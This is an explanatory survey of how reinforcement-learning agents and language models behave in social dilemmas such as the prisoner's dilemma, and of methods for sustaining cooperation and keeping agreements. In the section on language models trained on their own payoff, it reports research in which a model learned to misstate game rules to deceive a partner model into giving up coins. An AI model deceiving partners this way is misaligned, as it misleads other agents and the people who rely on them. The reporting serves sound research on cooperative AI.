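# Training agents in mixed-motive games to sustain cooperation and keep agreements

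## What mixed-motive games and agreements are

In a mixed-motive game, the interests of two or more players partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, describes a game by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. The players may be people, firms or states. Increasingly they are computer programs that learn from experience, ranging from small neural networks to language models, and researchers want to know how to train such programs to cooperate and to make and keep agreements.

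*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places mixed-motive games in the middle of a range, between games in which all payoffs rise and fall together and games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The middle is by far the largest part of the range. If two players have two actions each, and games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

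### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which helps the other (cooperate), or confess and let the other take the punishment (defect). With one common choice of payoffs, and agent A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

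| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's dominant action, meaning that A gets more by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own. A mixed-motive game like this one, in which each player gains by defecting but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

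Lowering the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Cooperating is then the best reply to a cooperator, and the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will defect. The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In the three-player version in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 1.5 if all contribute to a common pot and 1 if nobody does. A player who contributes nothing when the other two contribute gets 2.

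### Playing again

Cooperation is easier to sustain when the same two agents expect to meet again, because defecting today can lower an agent's payoff tomorrow. In a repeated game, they play the same payoff table each round and remember what happened. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, called the continuation probability, and otherwise ends. The same calculation applies if another round is certain but the agent values a payoff in that round at only δ times a payoff now.

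How large must δ be for cooperation to hold? Take the harshest strategy available, permanent punishment, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. If both agents follow it, each expects a total of 3/(1−δ). An agent that defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is stable when the former is at least as large as the latter. Multiplying both by 1−δ gives

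3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ, and so δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 1/2 the agents can expect two rounds, counting the present one, so cooperating and defecting are both worth 6, with defection earning 5 now and 1 later. At δ = 0.9 they can expect ten rounds, and cooperating is worth 30 while defecting is worth 14. The punishment is credible because an agent facing permanent defection can do no better than to defect as well. No milder strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation at a lower δ, a result that *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) takes from earlier proofs.

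Cooperation depends partly on neither agent knowing which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round 100, both defect in round 100, because nothing follows it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in round 99, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not behave like this. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in long games of known length play much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds.

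The calculation with permanent punishment is one case of a family of results that game theorists call the folk theorem, because it circulated in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of average payoffs that the table can produce can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than it could secure for itself. In the table above, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting, so steady cooperation, which gives each agent 3, qualifies. An arrangement in which A always cooperates and B defects every fourth round also qualifies. It gives B an average of 3.5 and A an average of 2.25, which is less than A would get from steady cooperation but still more than 1.

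Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ. This is a problem for training because once two agents have both learned to defect, neither gains by becoming more cooperative on its own. Repetition makes cooperation one of very many possible equilibria, so a training method has to select it, preferably in a fair form.

### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent punishment is useful for finding the threshold but works poorly in actual play. The simplest alternative is tit-for-tat, a strategy based on reciprocity that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It punishes a defection for only one round if the partner goes back to cooperating.

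That leniency raises the threshold for δ. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can defect, cooperate for one round to regain the other player's cooperation, and defect again, earning 5 and 0 in turn. Each pair of rounds is then worth 5, compared with 3 + 3δ for cooperating throughout, so cooperation is stable only if δ is at least 2/3.

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists and computer hobbyists to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod found that the best single predictor of a program's score was whether it was "nice", meaning that it never defected first. Permanent punishment is nice, but it came 7th of 14 entries in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was last among the 39 nice entries. Other programs defected occasionally to test whether their opponent would retaliate.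 Permanent punishment could not announce its threat beforehand, and after a single such test both sides were stuck in mutual defection for the rest of the match.

Some contestants submitted programs that learned during play, and none did very well. The programs mixed cooperation and defection while they explored, their partners retaliated against the defections, and the programs learned from the retaliation that defecting was the best choice. Trained agents can learn to defect in the same way.

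Tit-for-tat is itself vulnerable to noise. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and one defects by accident or misreads its partner's move. The partner retaliates, the first agent retaliates in turn, and the two then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round. Another error can restore cooperation or tip them into mutual defection. If rare, independent errors keep occurring, over a long enough game the pair spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the payoff table, and each agent averages 2.25 per round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss.

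Generous tit-for-tat and contrite tit-for-tat address this problem. The generous version leaves a certain share of defections unpunished, and the contrite version accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. Both did well when Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reran the second tournament with noise in 1995. But with the payoffs above and in a very long game, an agent that forgives more than one defection in three can be exploited, because a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages more than 3 per round at its expense.

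### From promises to contracts

The players so far have not communicated. Real dealings usually begin with talk, and ordinary language blurs together statements that differ in what backs them. Suppose a seller delivers goods now and the buyer is to pay next week. A completed sale is worth 3 to each and no sale is worth 1 to each, but if the goods are delivered and never paid for, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets 0. Once the buyer has the goods, not paying is worth more than paying, so the seller, foreseeing this, never ships. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, and both lose their harvests.

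If the buyer says "I will pay on Friday", that is a promise, an announced action that nothing outside the buyer enforces. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't change the payoffs and they bind nobody, so the buyer still gets 5 for not paying.

If the two settle on a price, a quality and a date, they have an agreement. The agreement is useful because it picks out one of the many arrangements that the folk theorem allows and defines what counts as a breach, but it does not change the payoffs.

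A commitment changes the payoffs. Suppose the buyer leaves a bond worth 3 with a bank and forfeits it if the payment does not arrive. Keeping the goods without paying now brings 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from paying, so even a selfish buyer pays and the seller can safely deliver. Any bond worth more than 2 would have the same effect. Axelrod credits Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie with working out that such a pledge reduces the gain from cheating, can reduce the victim's loss, and gives the seller information about the buyer. The buyer could also lock the money in an account that releases it on delivery, which removes the option of not paying.

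A contract is an agreement that something outside the parties enforces, such as a court that can seize money. It takes effect only when all parties consent, whereas one party can post a bond alone.

A commitment to cooperate can fail if it has the wrong form. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, an agent that commits to cooperate unconditionally lets its partner defect and be sure of getting 5. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment removes the dilemma. If A is bound to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Conditional commitments are much harder to build because they require tracking what the other agent does.

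### How agents learn to play

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its strategy by trying actions, receiving a number called the reward, and adjusting to collect more reward over time. The learned strategy is called a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's numerical weights.

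Policy-gradient methods change those weights directly. The policy assigns each action a probability. The agent plays for a while, compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it usually gets, and shifts the weights a little so that actions with better-than-usual results become more likely. The weights θ move in the direction of the average of (G − b) ∇ log π(a|o), where π(a|o) is the probability of action a given observation o, G is the reward collected from that point on, and b is the usual reward. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in weight space that most increases the quantity after it. Value-based methods instead learn to estimate the long-run reward of each action and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate.

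The agent also needs partners to learn with, and in self-play these are copies of itself, which improve as it does. Self-play produced superhuman go and chess players. Dafoe and colleagues note that in two-player games of pure conflict, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable and each comes with a worst-case guarantee, so it hardly matters which one self-play finds. The choice is very important in mixed-motive games, because equilibria differ in their payoffs and an agent that has settled into one convention with its copies may meet a partner that follows another.

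A payoff table with two actions leaves out most of what an agent has to learn. A Markov game replaces the table with a changing world. At each step the world is in some state, and every player observes part of it and acts. Their joint actions determine, with some randomness, the next state and each player's reward. A player's long-term payoff is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and plays the same role as δ above.

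In a Markov game, no single action means "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats cooperation as a property of a whole policy. It sorts policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measure of conduct, plays the two sorts against each other, and enters the average rewards in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the rewards meet two conditions. First, mutual cooperation must yield a higher reward than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. Second, there must be a motive to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator yields a higher reward than cooperating with one) or fear (defecting against a defector yields a higher reward than cooperating with one). The stag hunt is also a social dilemma under this wider definition.

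Leibo and colleagues built two such games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a time after two hits. Firing earns no reward. The agents were value-based learners with tiny networks, trained for 40 million steps. They became aggressive when apples were scarce or when removal lasted a long time, and stayed fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. In both games, the researchers found versions whose two-by-two payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma.

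The agents' behavior did not follow the payoff table. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each behavior. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so agents used the extra capacity to defect in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack.

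Even more surprisingly, agents with a higher discount factor (δ), which care more about the future, defected more readily in both games, although a higher δ makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, the likely reason is that the benefit of shooting a rival comes only later, when the shooter can collect apples undisturbed. The threshold of 1/2 applies only if the partner punishes defection. These agents each treated the other as part of the environment, and nothing in their training was meant to produce a partner that punishes defection.

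### Cooperative AI as a research programme

Biologists, economists and computer scientists had studied cooperation for decades before it became a programme within AI. Dafoe and colleagues, eight researchers mostly at DeepMind, set out the agenda for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020. They thought AI researchers had focused on the wrong problems. The field's best-known successes were in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where players have nothing to gain by cooperating. When they sorted citations by type of game, they found that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

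Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld followed in 2023 with a theoretical analysis of repetition and other arrangements that make cooperation rational. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues described the safety risks of advanced multi-agent systems, including conflict. Tewolde and colleagues address both topics in their experiments with language models.

The 2020 agenda calls for agents that understand what others believe and want, and that communicate usefully even where there is an incentive to deceive. It also calls for ways to make commitments, and for institutions, from informal norms to systems that pass on an agent's reputation to strangers. All of this is separate from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to want what its owner wants. Two agents that are each perfectly loyal to a different owner can still face the payoff table of 3s, 5s, 1s and 0s, and loyalty alone does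 not lead them to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the skills of cooperation are close to those of coercion, and a device that makes promises credible will usually make threats credible too.

*Cooperative Agents*, a course page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the formal definition of a cooperative agent an open area of research. It adds that somebody must want to deploy the agent. Most people and companies would probably choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. Few would want an agent that always cooperates, because it gets a payoff of 0 from every defector it meets.

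## Why ordinary reinforcement learning leads to defection

The simplest way to train agents for a mixed-motive game is to reward each agent with its own payoff and let them all learn at once. Each agent then treats its partners as part of a fixed environment, even though they are learning too. This approach, called naive training, usually ends in mutual defection in a social dilemma.

### The gradient in a single round

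Suppose agent A cooperates with probability p and agent B with probability q. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 used above, A's expected payoff is

V = 3pq + 0·p(1−q) + 5(1−p)q + 1·(1−p)(1−q).

A policy-gradient method changes p in whichever direction raises V. Holding q fixed, the gradient is

dV/dp = 3q − 5q − (1−q) = −(1+q).

Since q is at least 0, this is always negative, so A learns to cooperate less whatever B does. The push towards defection is strongest when B always cooperates, because defecting gains A 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

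Increasing p also raises B's expected payoff, by 4 − q per unit. This gain is at least 3 per unit, while A loses at most 2. More cooperation by A would therefore always raise the total payoff, but A's reward does not include B's payoff.

A neural network adjusts its weights rather than directly adjusting p, the probability of cooperating. If a standard sigmoid function converts the network's output into p, this adds a factor of p(1−p) to the gradient, which is tiny when p is close to 1. An agent that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it has few chances to learn that defecting earns more reward. Starting with a high p therefore delays the shift to defection but doesn't prevent it.

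### Why repetition alone is not a cure

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, but only against a partner that already reciprocates. Suppose B cooperates with probability x after A has cooperated and y after A has defected. Cooperating now costs A 1 + q and raises B's chance of cooperating in the next round by x − y. B's cooperation is worth 4 − p to A, where p is now A's own chance of cooperating in that next round. With continuation probability δ, cooperating pays only if

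δ(x − y)(4 − p) > 1 + q.

If B plays tit-for-tat and both agents are cooperating, then x − y, p and q all equal 1, and the condition becomes δ > 2/3, the threshold found earlier. An untrained network, however, acts almost at random, so all four probabilities are near 1/2 and x − y is near zero. Cooperating then lowers A's immediate payoff by about 1.5 and brings almost no later benefit. At δ = 0.9, A would gain by cooperating only if B were at least about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after A cooperates than after A defects.

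Naive training does not open up that gap. B gains from rewarding A's cooperation only if A reciprocates, which A has not learned to do. Both agents therefore cooperate less after every history, until there is hardly any cooperation left to reciprocate and they are stuck in defection.

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites reported the problem for small neural networks in 1996. Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed in 2018 that it also occurs with policy-gradient methods. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) recounts both findings.

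Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always lead to defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a donation game, in which a cooperating agent loses c and its partner gains b. The agents were value-based learners that saw both players' last moves. Two reciprocal strategies can be stable under this kind of learning: grim trigger if the discount factor exceeds c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift if it exceeds c/(b−c). Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after both players make the same move and defects otherwise. In simulations the agents reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift, because chance fluctuations in small batches of experience moved them out of mutual defection.

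How far this carries over depends on the payoffs. If b is 3 and c is 1, a discount factor above 1/2 is enough for win-stay, lose-shift to sustain cooperation. With the payoffs used here, no discount factor is high enough, because an agent that defects once gets 5, then 1 while both defect, before cooperation resumes. Cooperating throughout earns 3 in each of those two rounds, and 3 + 3δ is less than 5 + δ for every δ below 1.

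### Language models trained on their own payoff

Language models start with behavior learned from human writing and from further training in how to respond to people, rather than with random behavior, and many cooperate from the outset. Piche and colleagues used three games to test whether this would keep the models from also learning to defect.

The first is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, played for ten rounds with the same payoffs as here. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that a model could not just recall what it had read. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls, and each agent values each kind of item at 1 or 10. Both know all the values, and at least one kind of item is worth more to one agent than to the other. Each agent asks for a quantity of each item, and if the requests exceed the supply, the agents share it in proportion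 to what they asked for.

Trust-and-Split adds communication. Each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents each send one message, then request a share of ten coins. Afterwards both see the hands and the requests, so they can respond to a greedy request in the next round.

The temptation to defect in this game is small. If the agent with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, each agent averages 50 points a round, since each wins half the time. An agent that always asks for all ten coins averages 52.5 against a cooperator, a gain of 2.5, while the cooperator's average falls by 25, to 25. If both agents always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

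The training method, multi-agent GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is a policy gradient method that compares each result with a baseline reward from other games in the same batch that had the same random draws. Both players used the same weights. For each model, the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on with about 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model itself.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in the three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began with rewards above the level of mutual defection, and its rewards gradually fell towards that level. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before their rewards collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and became greedy without first improving. The agents in Trust-and-Split honestly told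 each other which hand they held, and then each asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen agent's reward rose above GPT-5 nano's, which fell. The agent sometimes misstated which hand beats which and claimed the coins, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim. The researchers could afford only one run, with GPT-5 nano set to low reasoning effort, so the result is an example of exploitation but weak evidence of how larger models would fare. It does show that a modest open model can learn to deceive a partner when its only reward is its own score.

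### Changing the reward

In the single-round game, both agents learn to cooperate if each maximizes the sum of both payoffs instead of only its own. The gradient then becomes −(1+q) + (4−q) = 3 − 2q, which is always positive.

Piche and colleagues trained agents to maximize the sum of both agents' payoffs in Trust-and-Split. These agents earned the most the game allows when paired with each other. They also kept cooperating when paired with the greedy agents from naive training, which took the maximum for themselves. An agent trained on the sum has no reason to withhold anything from a defector, because in this game the total is higher when the agent that values the coins more gets them, regardless of how that agent behaved before.

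Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a more selective change in 2018, borrowing inequity aversion from behavioral economics. An agent loses reward in proportion to how far it is behind its partner, with weight α, or ahead of its partner, with weight β. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if β is above 0.4. Being exploited is worth −5α, which is still less than the 1 from mutual defection. With β above 0.4, the agent therefore does best by cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors, which makes the game a stag hunt.

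That protects the agent better than a summed reward does, but cooperation is still hard to start. With β = 0.6 and α = 0, the gradient is 2q − 1, so an agent learns to cooperate only if its partner already cooperates more than half the time. Increasing α to 0.2 raises that threshold to two-thirds. Hughes and colleagues did find more cooperation with such rewards in Markov games where agents share a resource, but those games offer more ways to respond to a partner than a single payoff table does.

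In 2025, Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues applied the idea to a language model by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with rewards drawn from moral philosophy. One reward was the utilitarian sum of both players' payoffs. Another penalized the agent for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. With the payoffs used here, a penalty above 2 outweighs any gain from breaking that rule in a given round, and the agent can still defect without penalty if its partner defected in the previous round. Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy the model had already learned, and that some of what it learned carried over to other games.

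A penalty of this kind works because it depends on what the partner did. But the designer has to know in advance which actions count as defecting, and these are much harder to specify in a negotiation over ten coins with hidden values. Piche and colleagues' own remedy, Advantage Alignment, instead has each agent consider its effect on its partner.

### How language models play without such training

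Most language models in use have had no training on social dilemmas, and the evidence on how they play conflicts.

In early 2025 the worry was about reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player could keep 100 points or give them to its partner, who would receive double. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

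| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning coincided with much less cooperation in OpenAI's and Google's models. DeepSeek's model hardly cooperated even without reasoning, and Anthropic's hardly changed. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o itself reason in fifteen steps in a public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent.

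Defecting is the dominant action in a single round, so these results don't show that a model would refuse to reciprocate. The researchers therefore also had groups of four models play ten rounds of a public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on.

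*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. Each copy started every round with 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed around 14, and o1-mini only 5.4.

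But OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, giving 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. The high-effort agents still earned less than the 40 tokens a round they would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing.

Newer reasoning models mostly cooperate with a generous partner rather than free-ride. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an extortionate one. An extortionate partner cooperates just often enough to make cooperating with it worthwhile, while keeping the larger share for itself. In the last round with a generous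 partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3 was influenced by what it had been told about the partner beforehand.

De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating is the better action whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer models always did. Some of the older models' choices, cooperative or not, evidently had little to do with the payoffs. The newer models also differ in training data and size, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The scripted partner never learns, so we can't tell from the results how two such models would treat each other over time.

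Many smaller models instead cooperate more than people do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models through ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. People in such experiments cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Ten of the models, including Qwen3-32B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated 73 to 100 per cent of the time, while the other two, Qwen3-4B and Qwen1.5-7B, almost never did.

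### Post-training and the memory curse

In a long game, the amount of history a model can see also affects how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds in four social dilemmas. They tested Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, showing the models more past rounds reduced cooperation, an effect the researchers call the memory curse. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21 per cent when it saw eighty.

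Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the history's content, not just its length, had reduced cooperation. An occasional defection remains visible to the agent for many rounds and can prompt retaliation long after the partner has resumed cooperating. Removing step-by-step reasoning often made the decline in cooperation smaller.

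A follow-up, *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), traced the effect through training by comparing three stages of seven model lineages: the base model, trained only to predict text; the model after fine-tuning on example responses; and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. The lineages were OLMo 3 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Mistral/Zephyr 7B, Llama/Tülu 3 8B, InternLM2 7B, DeepSeekMath 7B and Nemotron-Cascade 8B. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of seven games, with access to either two or forty past rounds.

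Across the six games with two actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 points after the later training. Most of the increase in this effect therefore came before any reinforcement learning. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma with forty rounds visible, the base models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent after fine-tuning and 10 per cent after the later training.

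Some of the fall in cooperation after post-training may come from models learning to read the payoffs, so it doesn't establish that post-training makes them selfish. The base models cooperated between 53 and 54 per cent of the time in that game however much cooperation was worth, which is close to random choice. Later training can also increase cooperation. In the Nemotron lineage, a further stage of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised it again, although cooperation still declined with longer histories. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

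### How much the instructions explain

Some of these researchers told the models to maximize their points and others gave them no goal, which might explain why the results conflict.

An instruction to maximize payoff can't explain the free-riding reported in 2025. Li and Shirado's prompts describe the game and leave the choice of strategy open, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal. The reasoning models in both studies still settled on maximizing their own payoff.

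The instruction does not reliably produce defection either. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small models to maximize only their own total points. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds, and Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B in more than 87 per cent. They did so even when told that their partner would keep changing, whereas people's cooperation fell from 56 to 29 per cent in that condition. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE were less consistent, but both cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

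However, an instruction about the agent's character can have a large effect. When Bin Tareaf gave models a self-interested persona and changed nothing else, cooperation by Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B fell from 100 per cent to zero. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step had almost the same effect.

Details that don't change the game also affect cooperation. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. This complicates the results of Li and Shirado and of Gao and Raffo, who both listed the cooperative action first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a similar sensitivity to wording. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round when asked for an action without any reasoning, even though the prompt identified mutual defection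 as the equilibrium. The effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

Comparisons across languages have the same problem. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports large differences in cooperation between prompt languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the objective differently.

The instruction to maximize points did not cause the collapse of cooperation under naive training. Piche and colleagues gave their models this instruction from the start and kept the prompt the same throughout training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models still cooperated somewhat at first, earning more than mutual defectors would, and this cooperation disappeared when training rewarded them for maximizing their total points.

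## Training agents to reciprocate and to influence how partners learn

Cooperation pays when the partner reciprocates, but naive training rarely produces a partner that does. One remedy is to program the reciprocity by hand and leave only the details of cooperating and defecting to reinforcement learning. Another is opponent shaping, which changes the learning rule so that an agent takes account of how its actions affect what its partner learns. ("Opponent" here just means the partner, even in games where both can gain.)

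### Programming the reciprocity

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, but in a Markov game no single move means "cooperate", so the agent must first work out whether its partner has defected. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) presents a strategy called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which measures defection by how much payoff the partner gains by departing from cooperative play.

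The agent first learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy by playing against copies of itself. Each copy's reward is the sum of both payoffs while it learns to cooperate, and only its own payoff while it learns to defect. When the agent later meets a partner, it starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what the partner has gained by departing from that policy. To estimate the gain from a move, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times from both the partner's actual move and the move the cooperative policy would have made. It adds the difference in the partner's average payoff to the total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the defecting policy for k turns and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.

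In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2, then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each later round of mutual defection. If the continuation probability δ is 0.9, the expected loss from one round of punishment is only 1.8, which is less than the gain. Two rounds raise the loss to 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, so k is 2 for any α below about 1.7. Two rounds are enough whenever δ + δ² is greater than 1, which means δ is above about 0.62.

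Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the strategy in Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid where coins of two colors appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the partner's color makes the partner lose 2. Selfish agents learn to take every coin. The table shows average points per game. The middle column compares what each strategy scores when playing a selfish agent with what a second selfish agent would score in its place.

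| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Difference against a selfish agent | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only approximate Markov tit-for-tat made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger did as badly as constant defection because it treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection, even a harmless one such as taking a different route to the same coin. The results followed the same pattern in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. Agents learned this game from raw pixels, and the cooperative ones learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

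Lerer and Peysakhovich also fixed one player's strategy and let a new, selfish agent learn against it. In Coins, the new agent learned to exploit a constant cooperator but learned to cooperate with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and both players ended up with more points. They tried the same in Pong, but the learning algorithm was too unstable there.

To use this strategy, an agent must know its partner's payoffs and be able to simulate the game while playing it. The theory also assumes that there is one obvious way to cooperate and to divide the gains. Because the agent always returns to cooperation, a partner that never stops defecting gets a new chance to exploit it after every punishment.

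Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the first two requirements. Their agent observes only its own rewards and both players' actions. It learns a model of how the partner will respond to each action it might take. It estimates what an outcome is worth to the partner by swapping the roles in its own value estimates, which works if both players have the same actions and the same kind of incentives, even if the sizes of their payoffs differ. The cooperative policy maximizes the agent's own value plus a multiple of the role-swapped value. The defecting policy maximizes the agent's own value minus a multiple of the role-swapped value, which makes it hostile to the partner, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's defecting policy is only selfish.

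The agent also uses a different rule for switching to defection. It adds up the reward it has lost because of the partner's moves, compared with what it would expect from a cooperative partner, and defects for a fixed number of steps once the total is too high. The agent may therefore punish a partner for a mistake that gained the partner nothing.

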